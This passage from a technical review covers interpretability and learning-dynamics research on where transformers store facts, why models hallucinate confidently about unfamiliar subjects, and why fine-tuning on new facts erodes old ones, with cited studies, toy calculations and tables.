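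2. **Relation propagation.** Attention carries information from "is owned by" to the last position of the prompt.
3. **Extraction.** Attention in the upper layers moves the matching attribute, "Apple", from the subject to the last position.

To test the first step, they converted the subject's vector into a ranking of vocabulary tokens. In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 were words that Wikipedia uses in connection with the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at the subject's position cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention there cut it by less than 30%.

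They tested the other two steps by blocking attention from the last position. Blocking access to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking access to the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%, so the relation reaches the last position before the subject does.

Extracting a fact involves more than copying it from the subject's vector. In GPT-2 XL, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average in that vector, among roughly 50,000 tokens, and attention then moved it to first place. The right answer ranked first in the output of at least one attention layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers.

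The heads also stored some of the facts. In 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, a head's value and output matrices linked a token of the subject's name directly to the answer. In the linear toy model, these matrices hold all the facts. The percentages are approximate because Geva and colleagues applied the matrices to plain token embeddings instead of the enriched vectors that the heads receive.

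### Newer models complicate the picture

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated these tests on 17 models, with 100 correctly answered facts per model. Causal tracing again pointed to early feed-forward layers in most GPT models and in the Llama models. In Alibaba's Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect.

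A follow-up test gave a different result. Choe and colleagues restored the subject's information but kept the output of one important layer in its damaged state, then measured how much of the recovery disappeared:

| Model | Attention layer damaged | Feed-forward layer damaged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

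By this measure, Qwen depends on feed-forward layers as much as Llama does. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention, because information can bypass one damaged attention layer. When they instead set attention outputs to zero in five consecutive early layers, Qwen produced far fewer words related to the subject. They conclude that Qwen stores a substantial share of its facts in early attention.

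The experiments don't establish that, because early attention also combines the tokens of a name, and the model needs this step to look up the subject wherever the facts are stored. Choe and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how models split names into tokens. The results do show that the balance found in GPT-2 isn't universal, and that it varies even within the Llama family. In the zeroing test, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 relied on early feed-forward layers, while the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 relied on early attention.

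A more general weakness of tracing is that a restored vector contains everything that earlier layers computed, so its effect doesn't reveal which weights supplied the fact. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) therefore moved weights instead of vectors. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, on 1,000 invented facts about which actors appeared together in a film. They then ran each original model but switched to its fine-tuned weights at chosen tokens.

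Using the new weights only at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt recovered nearly all the new knowledge, while using them everywhere else recovered almost none. In some cases, one of the two places was enough. So a model can retrieve a new fact while it processes the name, as in subject enrichment, or just before it answers.

To find the weights behind the late retrieval, Nief and colleagues compared two fine-tuned models. The first was trained on each pair of actors in both orders. The second was trained on the same kinds of sentences but with each pair in only one order, which usually leaves a model unable to answer in the reverse order. They then transferred parts of the first model into the second at the last token. In Gemma and Llama 3, the attention output matrices and feed-forward layers from the last quarter of the network recovered most of the missing knowledge,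 while feed-forward layers alone did clearly worse.

The attention output matrix is one of the two matrices that the toy models merge into their value matrix, so training had changed attention weights in a way that mattered for specific facts. Nief and colleagues suggest that these weights trigger retrieval from the feed-forward layers. These weights could also hold part of the fact, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two possibilities.

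### Training with one part frozen

Another approach is to prevent one part from learning and see how much the rest can store. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained small transformers on 262,144 random pairs with 512 possible answers. In each variant, some weights kept their random starting values:

| What stays random | Pairs recalled | Trainable parameters | Bits stored per trainable parameter |
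|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 790,400 | 2.98 |
| Feed-forward layers | 19% | 394,880 | 1.13 |
| Key and query matrices | 69% | 724,352 | 2.25 |
| The attention pattern itself | 67% | 724,736 | 2.18 |

Freezing the feed-forward layers reduced recall the most. This was partly because it halved the number of trainable parameters, but each remaining one also stored less. The model still recalled about 50,000 pairs, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. Its attention weights and embeddings must have stored the pairs it didn't guess.

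Learned attention patterns also improve recall. Training the key and query matrices added only 9% more parameters but raised recall from 69% to 100%. The true gain may be larger, since a model that recalled every fact might have been able to store more. Dong and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers do most of the memorizing but depend on attention to do it well.

None of these variants isolates the place where the toy models store facts, because the value matrices could still learn when the keys and queries were frozen. Freezing only the value and output matrices would be a better test. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024) did compare models of equal size, and found that accuracy grew linearly with the number of parameters in a transformer without feed-forward layers, but not in a transformer with them.

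### Common continuations and specific facts

Feed-forward layers also store associations that interfere with facts. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, trained a two-layer transformer on sequences in which a trigger character was followed half the time by a target character and otherwise by a generic one. The target changed from sequence to sequence, while the generic character was always the same. The model learned to predict both. When they removed the second feed-forward layer, the model predicted the target with a probability of about 0.98. That layer had stored the generic association, while attention found the target in the context.

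Their theory attributes this split to noise in the gradients. The feed-forward layer receives the trigger directly, so it needs only a modest number of training sequences to learn what usually follows. Attention averages over the whole sequence, which dilutes the signal. The number of sequences it needs to learn the same association grows in proportion to vocabulary size.

The same pattern appears in Pythia 1B. Given "Madrid is located in", the model assigned a probability of 0.50 to "the" and 0.08 to "Spain". After Chen and colleagues removed the weaker components of some feed-forward weights, the probability of "the" fell to 0.03 and that of "Spain" rose to 0.30.

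This doesn't mean that attention stores the fact about Madrid. Chen and colleagues class factual recall as reasoning from context because it combines a subject with a relation, whereas their "distributional" associations depend only on the last token. Their method of trimming weights usually works best on later layers, so the early layers, which add information about the subject, could still supply "Spain". Feed-forward layers may therefore contain both the fact and the generic continuation that competes with it.

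When the small model had no feed-forward layers, its value matrix learned both kinds of association. This agrees with the toy result, in which either the value matrix or the feed-forward layers can store associations, and suggests that training uses whichever part is available.

### A successful edit doesn't prove the location

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues objected to using edits as evidence of where a model stores a fact. A successful edit doesn't show that the edited place was necessary or the best one, or that edits work better where tracing finds a stronger effect. The researchers found that edits elsewhere in the network could also change a fact.

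Suppose attention stores every fact in the toy model, and the prompt "France, capital" gives Paris a score of 2 and Tokyo a score of 1. Adding a feed-forward memory that responds to France by raising Tokyo's score by 2 changes the answer to Tokyo. The edit works even though the feed-forward layer never held the original fact, because all layers add to the same final scores.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best possible edit at a given location. In their example, edits at random locations could be as effective as retraining the whole model. They conclude that a successful edit at a location is little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour.

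A failed edit is also weak evidence that a fact is stored somewhere else. Garcia and colleagues' one-layer transformer stores its facts in the feed-forward layer by design, yet established editing methods scored as low as about 30% when changing 10% of them.

This objection weakens the three-step account less than the original case for middle layers, because the three-step account rests on switching off parts of the model rather than on edits. Weight grafting addresses the objection more directly, because it uses weights produced by training and tests whether they are sufficient and whether they are necessary. But it requires copies of the model from before and after it learned the facts, and Nief and colleagues applied it only to fine-tuning, so their results don't show where facts from pretraining are stored.

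### The theorems store facts in a different place

The theorems on staged learning describe a model with no feed-forward layer, which stores all its facts in the attention value matrix. Zucchet and colleagues found similar stages in transformers trained on biographies, but they think the facts are stored in feed-forward layers, partly because of the tracing studies. If they are right, the theorems explain how the value matrix grows, while the models they are meant to describe store facts mainly in feed-forward weights.

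In the toy model, the value matrix turns "France" into a mixture of all the answers associated with it. Early feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL do much the same at the subject's last token. The toy model then adds a separate set of scores based on the relation, while a trained model uses the relation to select from the mixture.

The timing is harder to carry over. In the toy model, a subject's effect on the answer is a product of two small weights that grow together. In a full transformer, it also depends on gathering the name and on both layers of feed-forward weights. As a rough illustration, suppose n equal weights multiply together and each grows at a rate g times the product of the others. The time to grow from a small size α to 1 is

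$$\frac{1}{g}\ln\frac1\alpha\ \text{ for } n=2,\qquad \frac1g\left(\frac1\alpha-1\right)\ \text{ for } n=3$$

With α = 0.01, that is 4.6/g for two weights and 99/g for three. Real transformers don't start with such uniformly small weights, but the example shows that formulas for the plateau's length depend on where the facts are stored and how many steps lead to them.

Whether the stages occur depends much less on this, since they also appear in Hawk, which has no attention. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the stages arise because the data contain many people and few attributes. The toy theory is consistent with this, but its account of which weights cause the delay remains an analogy for full transformers.

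Theorists have begun to analyse models that store facts in the feed-forward layer. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) studies training in one such model, which uses three hidden units for each pair of subject and answer. But the feed-forward layer is frozen, so the analysis covers how a model learns to use stored facts and not how it stores them. It could also help to train models of equal size on the biographies, some with frozen feed-forward layers and some with frozen value matrices, and compare how the plateau lengthens as people are added.

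### Facts as distances between embeddings

Both sides of this debate assume that a model stores separate pairs. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, argue that models can instead arrange their embeddings so that related items lie close together. They contrast two ways of scoring v as the answer to u:

$$\underbrace{e_u^\top W e_v}_{\text{associative}}\qquad\qquad \underbrace{e_u\cdot e_v}_{\text{geometric}}$$

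An associative memory stores pairs of items in the matrix W, and its embeddings are arbitrary. A geometric memory stores the pairs in the embeddings themselves, and two items that never appeared together can still have nearby embeddings if a chain of other items connects them.

The main experiment used a graph in which many separate paths lead out from one central point. The model had to memorize which points are neighbours. Even when it was trained only on neighbouring pairs, its embeddings of a path's first and last points became more similar to each other than to its embeddings of points on other paths.

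This arrangement made it easy for a model to name the first point of a path when given the last. A model using a lookup table would have to trace the path back one step at a time. Models with frozen embeddings failed at the task, but those with trainable embeddings reached up to 100% accuracy on paths that had not appeared in full during training, in graphs of up to 50,000 points.

Lack of space doesn't explain the geometry, since the same small networks could memorize the pairs associatively when their embeddings were frozen. The associative solution also formed faster, taking two steps of gradient descent on a tiny graph, while the geometry took about 100. The toy theory could therefore be right about early learning but wrong about how a model stores facts later.

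If facts are stored in the geometry of the embeddings, it may be unclear which matrix contains a given fact. Each embedding is involved in every fact about its item, so changing the embedding for France to edit one fact could disturb others. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that this may limit editing and make recall less exact. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained the embeddings, each subject's embedding held its answers in superposition, and the facts moved out of the layers that models with fixed embeddings use.

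It is uncertain how far this applies to language models, because the evidence comes from artificial graphs. Geva and colleagues found that the token embeddings in GPT-2 XL contained much less information about subjects than the vectors in later layers. However, a geometry could also form in those later layers. Geometry matters less for the synthetic biographies, whose attributes are random and so have little overall structure to discover. Real facts have more structure, since cities belong to countries and people who work together often share an employer, a field and a place.

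## In what sense do models hallucinate before they know the facts?

Before they know the facts, models hallucinate only in the sense that they have to guess and are usually wrong. In the relation-only stage, a model asked for the capital of France spreads its probability over all the capitals. It is calibrated, so an answer it gives a probability of 1/8 is correct one time in eight. Overconfident hallucination, in which the model puts most of its probability on one wrong answer, starts after the plateau, when the model also starts to learn individual facts. Researchers call both kinds of error hallucination, but the two have different causes and need different remedies.

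### Equally wrong, but not equally confident

Suppose a relation has eight equally common answers and a model has learned nothing about the subject. It could give each answer a probability of 1/8, or pick one answer at random, give it 0.9, and divide the remaining 0.1 among the other seven.

| Prediction | Chance that a sampled answer is right | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 on every answer | 12.5% | 2.08 |
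| 0.9 on one random answer | 12.5% | 3.73 |

The confident model's loss is only 0.11 in the one case in eight where its top answer is correct, but 4.25 in the other seven. Both models have the same accuracy, so measuring accuracy doesn't reveal the difference between them.

Loss can, provided the subject was never in the training data. The model then has no information about the right answer, so its average loss is

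$$-\frac18\sum_{a}\ln \hat p(a)\ \ge\ \ln 8$$

The two sides are equal only when the model gives all eight answers the same probability. Any loss above the no-knowledge baseline therefore measures unfounded confidence. This measure doesn't work for subjects in the training data, because known facts can offset the loss from confident errors.

A reader who sees only one answer can't tell the difference either. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A model with 90% of its probability on one date would give three different dates less than 3% of the time, so DeepSeek-V3's probability was probably spread over several dates, even though it stated each one as a fact.

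### The test on held-out people

Zucchet and colleagues looked for overconfidence by testing their biography model on 16,000 invented people not in its training data. They compared its predictions for these people with its predictions for people it had trained on, using four measures: the loss on attributes, accuracy, the average probability of the most likely token, and the entropy of the predictions, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens.

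The loss on held-out people rose above the no-knowledge baseline shortly after the plateau. Since the model could not have learned these people's attributes, its predictions about them must have become overconfident as it learned about the people in its training data.

The model was still less confident about held-out people than about people it was trained on, with a lower average probability for its top token and higher entropy in its predictions. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that hallucinations can be detected to some extent, but they call the experiment preliminary. It compares averages, so it doesn't show how reliably one could classify a single answer. The averages also include every token of an attribute. Once a city's name has begun with "New", for example, the model may be confident about the next token whether or not it was trained on that person, so the gap could be wider on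 the first token alone.

### Why a memory is confident about inputs it never stored

The toy transformer used in the theorems on staged learning wouldn't show this overconfidence. Its embeddings are orthogonal, so a new subject doesn't overlap with anything in memory, and the weights for that subject are still near zero. Even after training, the model would answer a question about a new country from the relation alone, which is the calibrated response.

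Overlapping embeddings change this. The following is a calculation for the linear memory, not an experimental result. Let the memory store N pairs with strength c, so that W is c times the sum of their outer products. A stored input gives its own answer a score of about c. An input that was never stored gives answer a the score

$$c\sum_{x}(u_a\cdot u_{f(x)})\,(e_x\cdot e_{\text{new}})$$

If each stored input has its own answer, crosstalk gives one of these terms a variance of 1/d and each of the others a variance of 1/d². The scores for a new input are therefore random, with a spread (standard deviation) of about

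$$c\,\sqrt{\frac1d+\frac{N}{d^2}}$$

For d = 64 and N = 128, the spread is 0.22c. Training on known inputs pushes c up, because a larger c lowers their loss, and the random scores for new inputs grow in proportion. Softmax then turns these larger differences into more confident predictions. The table gives estimates for this memory, which has 128 possible answers and a no-knowledge baseline of 4.85 nats:

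| Strength c | Known input: probability of the right answer | Known input: loss | New input: highest probability | New input: average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 4.85 | 0.8% | 4.85 |
| 2 | 5% | 2.99 | 2% | 4.95 |
| 4 | 23% | 1.48 | 5% | 5.22 |
| 6 | 58% | 0.54 | 10% | 5.68 |

This reproduces the main features of the held-out test. Confidence rises for both known and new inputs but stays lower for new ones. Overconfidence also becomes visible shortly after knowledge does, because the loss on new inputs at first rises in proportion to c², while the loss on known inputs falls in proportion to c.

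The formula also implies that a crowded memory should be more overconfident. Increasing the number of stored pairs from 128 to 512 raises the spread from 0.22c to 0.38c. Zucchet and colleagues similarly conjecture that adding people to a linear memory of fixed size would bring the vectors for their names closer together and so narrow the confidence gap. In the calculation, however, two random names overlap by about the same amount no matter how many are stored. The spread rises because a new name picks up crosstalk from more of them.

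So far the experiments don't support the conjecture. Zucchet and colleagues report that progressively increasing the population size made little difference to their measures. But their model had about 12 parameters for every bit of information in the biographies, so its memory may not have been crowded enough for the effect to show.

Two features of the biographies should make crosstalk worse than the formula suggests. First, people share answers, so several overlaps add up for each answer. If the 128 inputs share eight answers, the spread is 0.53c instead of 0.22c. Second, people share parts of their names. Each name combines one of 900 first names, one of 900 middle names and one of 1,000 last names, so a new person shares each part with roughly 65 to 70 of the 64,000 people in the training data.

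A feed-forward layer can counteract this by raising overlaps to a power, as in Nichani and colleagues' construction. Cubing the overlaps between inputs would shrink the spread from 0.22c to about 0.01c if the layer is wide enough. A model could therefore store facts without becoming confident about new names. Training may not find such a solution, however, because a model that never trains on unfamiliar names isn't penalized for being confident about them.

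### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, explain hallucination without any reference to how a model stores facts. They consider arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch, which nobody can work out from other facts. The argument goes as follows:

1. Count the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Their share of the data estimates how often further text from the same source would contain a fact that the model has never seen. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing.
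2. A calibrated model has to reserve about that much probability for facts outside its training data.
3. It can't tell which unseen claims are true, and false ones far outnumber true ones. Nearly all the reserved probability therefore goes to falsehoods.

If half of all statements about lunches appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should make up about half of the lunches it writes about. Facts that appear repeatedly, such as the titles of well-known articles, give no statistical reason to hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity could explain why models make up such titles.

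Kalai and colleagues extended this to questions and to models that can say "I don't know". With N training examples, of which a share sr are questions that appear only once with an answer, the error rate is, with a probability of at least 99%, no lower than

$$sr-\frac{2}{|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

|E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. δ measures miscalibration. If 20% of the examples are birthdays that appear once, and N is 100 million, the error rate is at least about 18% minus δ.

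The same paper argues that pretraining makes δ small. Suppose a model puts 90% of its probability on its favourite answers, but those answers are right only 12.5% of the time. Scaling down the probability of every favourite would lower the cross-entropy loss, so training isn't finished. The magnitude of δ equals the rate at which the loss changes under this rescaling, so training should bring δ close to zero if the model is flexible enough to rescale its answers. A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), makes the same distinction between one-off details, which lead to unavoidable errors, and recurring regularities such as grammar, which don't.

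The relation-only stage fits this account closely. Kalai and colleagues relate a model's error rate when generating answers to its error rate on a yes-or-no test in which half the proposed answers are right. If a question has C possible answers and the error rate on the test can't be brought below e using the model's probabilities, the model's generated answers are wrong at least 2(1 − 1/C)e of the time. A model that ignores the subject can't do better than chance on the test, so e is 1/2. With eight possible answers, the bound is 7/8, which is exactly how often the model is wrong.

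The bound is also 7/8 for the model that assigns probability 0.9 to a random answer, because the bound depends on errors and not on confidence. It therefore explains why a model without knowledge gives wrong answers, but not why the biography model was so confident in them.

### Calibrated on familiar people only

The prediction of calibration after pretraining is compatible with the finding of overconfidence, because the argument for calibration covers only questions that resemble the training data. In a standard biography run, each person appears about 32 times, so almost nobody appears just once, and the bound allows an error rate of zero on the people in the training data. The held-out people never appear, so training does not penalize the model for putting 90% of the probability on one city for each of them. Kalai and colleagues list questions that differ from the training data as a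 separate cause of error.

Unlike the biographies, web text keeps introducing new names. Each time a model confidently predicts the wrong birthplace for someone it has never seen, the loss is high and training lowers that confidence. Real pretraining should therefore produce less overconfidence about unfamiliar people than the biographies did. OpenAI data reproduced by Kalai and colleagues give some indirect evidence for this, since GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. However, those questions don't directly test unfamiliar names.

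The finding that a growing population made little difference counts somewhat against this explanation. But people who join a population normally keep reappearing, so most of the training biographies would still be about people who had already appeared. A better test would add a steady stream of people who each appear only once, then check whether the loss on held-out people stays at the baseline.

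### When memory is the limit

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, offer a competing explanation in which the model has seen every fact, so it only has to accept the claims it has seen and reject all others. They ask how a model should do this when it can store only a limited number of bits per fact and false claims vastly outnumber true ones.

The best strategy under the usual logarithmic loss turns out to be lopsided. The model gives every fact the same high confidence, gives most false claims a confidence of zero, and gives the remaining false claims exactly the same confidence as the facts. With b bits per fact, that remaining share is

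$$q=2^{-b}$$

To see why, suppose a memory stores a three-bit fingerprint of each fact and accepts any claim whose fingerprint matches. It accepts all the facts, but also one false claim in eight, by chance. Ten bits would reduce this to about one in a thousand. No confidence threshold can remove the false claims that pass, because their fingerprints match just as those of the facts do.

Guo and Li tested this by training two-layer transformers to label 15,145 random strings of letters as true and other random strings as false. The models still gave some false strings the same high confidence as true ones. They stored close to two bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with one parameter per true string would accept about a quarter of false strings, and the results for a model of this size came within about 12% of the most efficient use of memory. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language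 model, on 10,000 book numbers or random ID numbers gave similar results, within 14% to 22% of the optimum. When the researchers gave more weight to recognizing true strings, the small models accepted many more false ones.

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, describe hallucination of this kind as "unwanted generalization" of confidence from known facts to other claims. That is also a fair description of the linear memory, where a new input borrows its scores from the stored ones. They prove that if a model has R nats of information per fact and recognizes a share α of the facts, it must accept at least this share of false claims:

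$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{R+h(\alpha)}{\alpha}\right),\qquad h(\alpha)=-\alpha\ln\alpha-(1-\alpha)\ln(1-\alpha)$$

With three bits per fact, or 2.08 nats, a model that recognizes every fact must accept at least 12.5% of false claims. If it recognizes only half the facts, the minimum falls to 0.4%. A model can therefore avoid most hallucinations by rejecting many facts it could have recognized.

Learning rules uses up memory too. Xu and colleagues trained transformers on arbitrary facts and on facts that follow from rules, such as the rule that a father's mother is a grandmother. With more rules to learn, models of the same size accepted more false claims about the arbitrary facts, though larger models were less affected.

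Limited memory probably doesn't explain the overconfidence in the biography experiment. By Guo and Li's formula, recognizing the 64,000 known names while wrongly accepting only 1% of others would take 6.6 bits per person, or about 425,000 bits in total. That adds 11% to the 3.8 million bits in the biographies, and the model had spare parameters. But its training data contained no examples of unknown people, so it was never trained to tell them apart from known ones.

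The three explanations predict different effects from changes in training:

| Cause of the errors | If each fact appears more often | If the model has more memory |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that appear only once | Fewer errors | No change for facts it has never seen |
| Too few bits per fact | No change if memory per fact stays the same | Fewer false claims accepted |
| Crosstalk from stored facts | More confidence about new subjects | Less crosstalk relative to the signal |

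More than one of these can apply to the same model. A rare birthday may be missing from the training data, a common one may have been displaced from memory, and an unfamiliar name may resemble a familiar one.

### Recognizing unknown names

Whether a model can avoid hallucinating depends partly on whether it can tell known subjects from unknown ones. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) calls a related ability knowledge awareness. The linear memory can tell them apart as long as it isn't too full. For a known input, the scores of the wrong answers have about the same random spread as all the scores for a new input. If the memory recalls its facts reliably, the right answer scores higher than the wrong ones, so the top score is usually higher for a known input than for a new one.

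With 128 pairs in 64 dimensions, the top score is typically about c for a known input and 0.56c for a new one. A threshold between the two would catch most unknown inputs. The difference is harder to see in the probabilities because, if c keeps growing, softmax eventually gives the top answer a probability close to 1 in both cases.

Hallucinations can also be detected in real models. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies that did this using a model's internal computations, its token probabilities, or its answers to further questions. They see no conflict with their own theory, since a model trained to predict text should produce a plausible guess even if it could identify it as a guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues on similar grounds that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain.

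Current tests discourage models from saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for that answer, so guessing could only help. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At t = 0.5, the deduction is one point.

Penalizing wrong answers would work for one kind of hallucination but not the other. A calibrated model with eight equally likely answers is 12.5% confident in each, so it would abstain. A model that is 90% confident in a random answer would respond and lose an average of 0.75 points per question. Penalties would help the second model only if further training on unfamiliar subjects also corrected its confidence, or if it could use another internal signal that the subject is unknown.

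The evidence doesn't show how good that signal could be. In the linear memory, nearly every new input gets somewhat less confidence than a known one, so a confidence threshold separates the two well. In Guo and Li's optimum, most unknown claims get no confidence but a few get as much as real facts, so no threshold can separate those few from facts. Zucchet and colleagues measured the average confidence for held-out people, which both patterns would lower. Plotting the confidence for each of the 16,000 people would show which pattern the biography model follows.

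## Why are new facts slow to learn in fine-tuning, and why do old ones suffer?

New facts are slow to learn because a model must store each one separately. The model loses old facts because the same weights store old and new ones, so correcting the answer about one person also shifts the answers about people with similar vectors. Changes that help many new facts at once happen fastest, so recall of the old facts can collapse before the model has learned many of the new ones.

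### Fine-tuning on new people

Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model, which already knew 64,000 invented people, on biographies of 1,000 to 16,000 new ones. Within the first few hundred steps, its loss on the old people rose close to the no-knowledge baseline, although it still answered some questions about them correctly. It had learned very little about the new people by then, and learned about them only later. Performance on the old people suffered more when there were more new people.

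At the standard 128 biographies per step, the first hundred steps cover 12,800 biographies. That is fewer than one for each of the 16,000 new people, so memorizing them can't have caused the early damage.

Replay reduced the final damage and helped the model regain what it had lost, but it didn't prevent the early drop. In runs with 4,000 new people, Zucchet and colleagues varied how often each old person appeared relative to each new one, from 1/32 as often to twice as often. Even at the lowest setting, a third of the biographies were about old people.

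Fine-tuning went much better on people the model had already seen. Zucchet and colleagues pretrained a model on 128,000 people, including 8,000 "celebrities" who appeared eight times as often as the rest. The other 120,000 had about 11 biographies each, and the model's accuracy on them was about 50%. Fine-tuning on these rarer people raised it to almost 70% without a rapid collapse. The harm therefore comes from training on unfamiliar names, rather than from more training in itself.

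New facts are "slow" to learn in the sense that the model forgets old ones faster. In biography experiments with Pythia, Wang and colleagues found that a model that already knew 100,000 people learned 20,000 new ones faster than an untrained model. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on one group of people after another, and later groups became easier to learn, probably because the attention patterns had improved. These results count against the prediction that added facts need more repetitions than the original ones. The fine-tuning runs also used a lower learning rate than pretraining (0.00003, compared with a peak of 0.0004), which would slow learning regardless of what the model already knew.

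The slow part of fine-tuning is writing new facts into the weights, while learning to use stored facts can be very quick. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, a model with a frozen store of facts often needed only eight training sequences to learn to look them up.

### Attention patterns barely change

Zucchet and colleagues mostly rule out changes in attention patterns as the reason old facts suffer during fine-tuning. If new names disrupted the recall circuit, the stored facts could be intact but out of reach. The researchers measured how strongly the last token of a name attends to the rest of the name, how strongly the model attends to the name when it predicts an attribute, and how concentrated its attention is. All three measures stayed remarkably stable during fine-tuning, though such averages could miss a change in a few important heads.

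They then reproduced the behaviour in a memory with no attention, a feed-forward network with one hidden layer of 256 units. The network had to assign each key, a random 64-dimensional vector, to one of 30 values. After training on 8,192 pairs, it learned new pairs much as the language model had. Performance on old pairs dropped early, more new pairs did more damage, and replay partly helped. Further training on old pairs was again much less harmful.

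The toy network has about 33,000 weights to store 8,192 answers, which contain about 40,000 bits. That is 0.8 weights per bit, compared with about 12 in the language model. The toy network shows that a feed-forward memory is enough to produce the pattern, but it may exaggerate the damage because it is far more crowded.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) saw old facts collapse even in a transformer without feed-forward layers, made only of attention layers. Most of the harmful change was in the value and output matrices, while the key and query matrices contributed little. So the damage occurs where the model stores its associations, whether in feed-forward or attention layers.

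### One gradient step in a linear memory

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, derive the interference from the linear memory. One step of gradient descent on a new fact, with learning rate η, changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W=\eta\,\Big(u_{\text{right}}-\sum_y p_y\,u_y\Big)\,e_{\text{new}}^\top$$

where p_y is the probability the model gives to answer y. The bracket is the error: the vector for the right answer minus the average of the answers the model predicted. Multiplying by an old subject's vector gives the change in the memory's output for that subject:

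$$\Delta W\,e_{\text{old}}=\eta\,(e_{\text{new}}\cdot e_{\text{old}})\,\Big(u_{\text{right}}-\sum_y p_y\,u_y\Big)$$

The old subject therefore receives the correction for the new one, scaled by the overlap between their vectors.

Suppose a memory holds France → Paris and Japan → Tokyo with strength 4, and the new fact is Chile → Santiago. The answer vectors are orthogonal, and Chile's vector has a dot product of 0.8 with France's and zero with Japan's. Chile then borrows a score of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 for Paris, so the model is confidently wrong before training starts. The error is +0.96 for Santiago, −0.92 for Paris and −0.04 for Tokyo. With a learning rate of 2, one step has these effects:

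| Query | Paris | Tokyo | Santiago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, before | 92% | 4% | 4% |
| Chile, after | 33% | 8% | 59% |
| France, before | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| France, after | 69% | 5% | 26% |

The overlap between Chile and France leads the model to give Paris a high probability as Chile's capital. Correcting that error then also lowers the score of Paris for France. With an overlap of 0.1 instead of 0.8, that score would fall by 0.09 instead of 1.48, and the probability of Paris for France would fall by only about half a percentage point. An overlap eight times larger therefore lowers the score about 17 times as much.

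Overconfidence about unfamiliar people, which appears as soon as a model starts to learn facts, makes this worse, mostly because it takes longer to correct. With 30 possible answers, a model that spreads its probability evenly has an error vector of length 0.98. If it instead puts 90% on one wrong answer, the length is 1.34, only 37% more. But the right answer's score is then 5.6 below the wrong one's, and the error stays large until training has closed most of that gap. For a fact the model already recalls with 95% probability, the error is only about 0.05, which helps explain why more training on familiar people does little harm.

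With many new facts, the effects on an old one partly cancel. Kaplan and colleagues show that, if the new answers are all different, the random part of the total change in an old answer's score has a spread of order

$$\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{M\,\overline{\rho^2}}{d}}$$

where M is the number of new facts and ρ² is the squared overlap, averaged over them. The model forgets the old fact when the change exceeds its margin over the best wrong answer. Going from 1,000 to 16,000 new facts, with one step on each, would make the spread four times as large. This agrees with the finding that more new people do more damage.

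### What the new facts have in common

Some changes don't cancel, because the vectors in a real model are not random. Every question about a birthplace has similar wording, so the vectors that represent these questions share a component. In Palit and colleagues' toy memory, any two keys have an overlap of about α. The keys pass through a first matrix to give hidden states, which the model then normalizes to a fixed length and reads out as answers. During fine-tuning on n new facts, the hidden state of a new fact b and that of an old fact change at these rates:

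$$\frac{dh_b}{dt}\approx-\frac1n\,\delta_b-\alpha\,\bar\delta,\qquad \frac{dh_{\text{old}}}{dt}\approx-\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

Here δ_b is the error for that one fact and δ̄ is the average error over all the new facts. With 128 new facts and α = 0.5, δ̄ has a weight of 1/2 and δ_b has a weight of 1/128, so the model corrects the new facts' shared error 64 times faster than it learns any one of them. This shared correction also affects every old fact, so the old facts suffer before the model learns the new ones.

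The average error is large only if the new facts pull in the same direction. To test this, Palit and colleagues split the possible answers for each attribute into two halves. They trained their transformer on 2,000 people in group A, whose answers all came from the first half, and 2,000 in group B, whose answers came from the second. Then they fine-tuned it on 500 new people without replay:

| New people's answers | Recall of group A | Recall of group B |
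|---|---|---|
| From B's half only | Collapses, partly recovers, then slowly erodes | Mostly intact |
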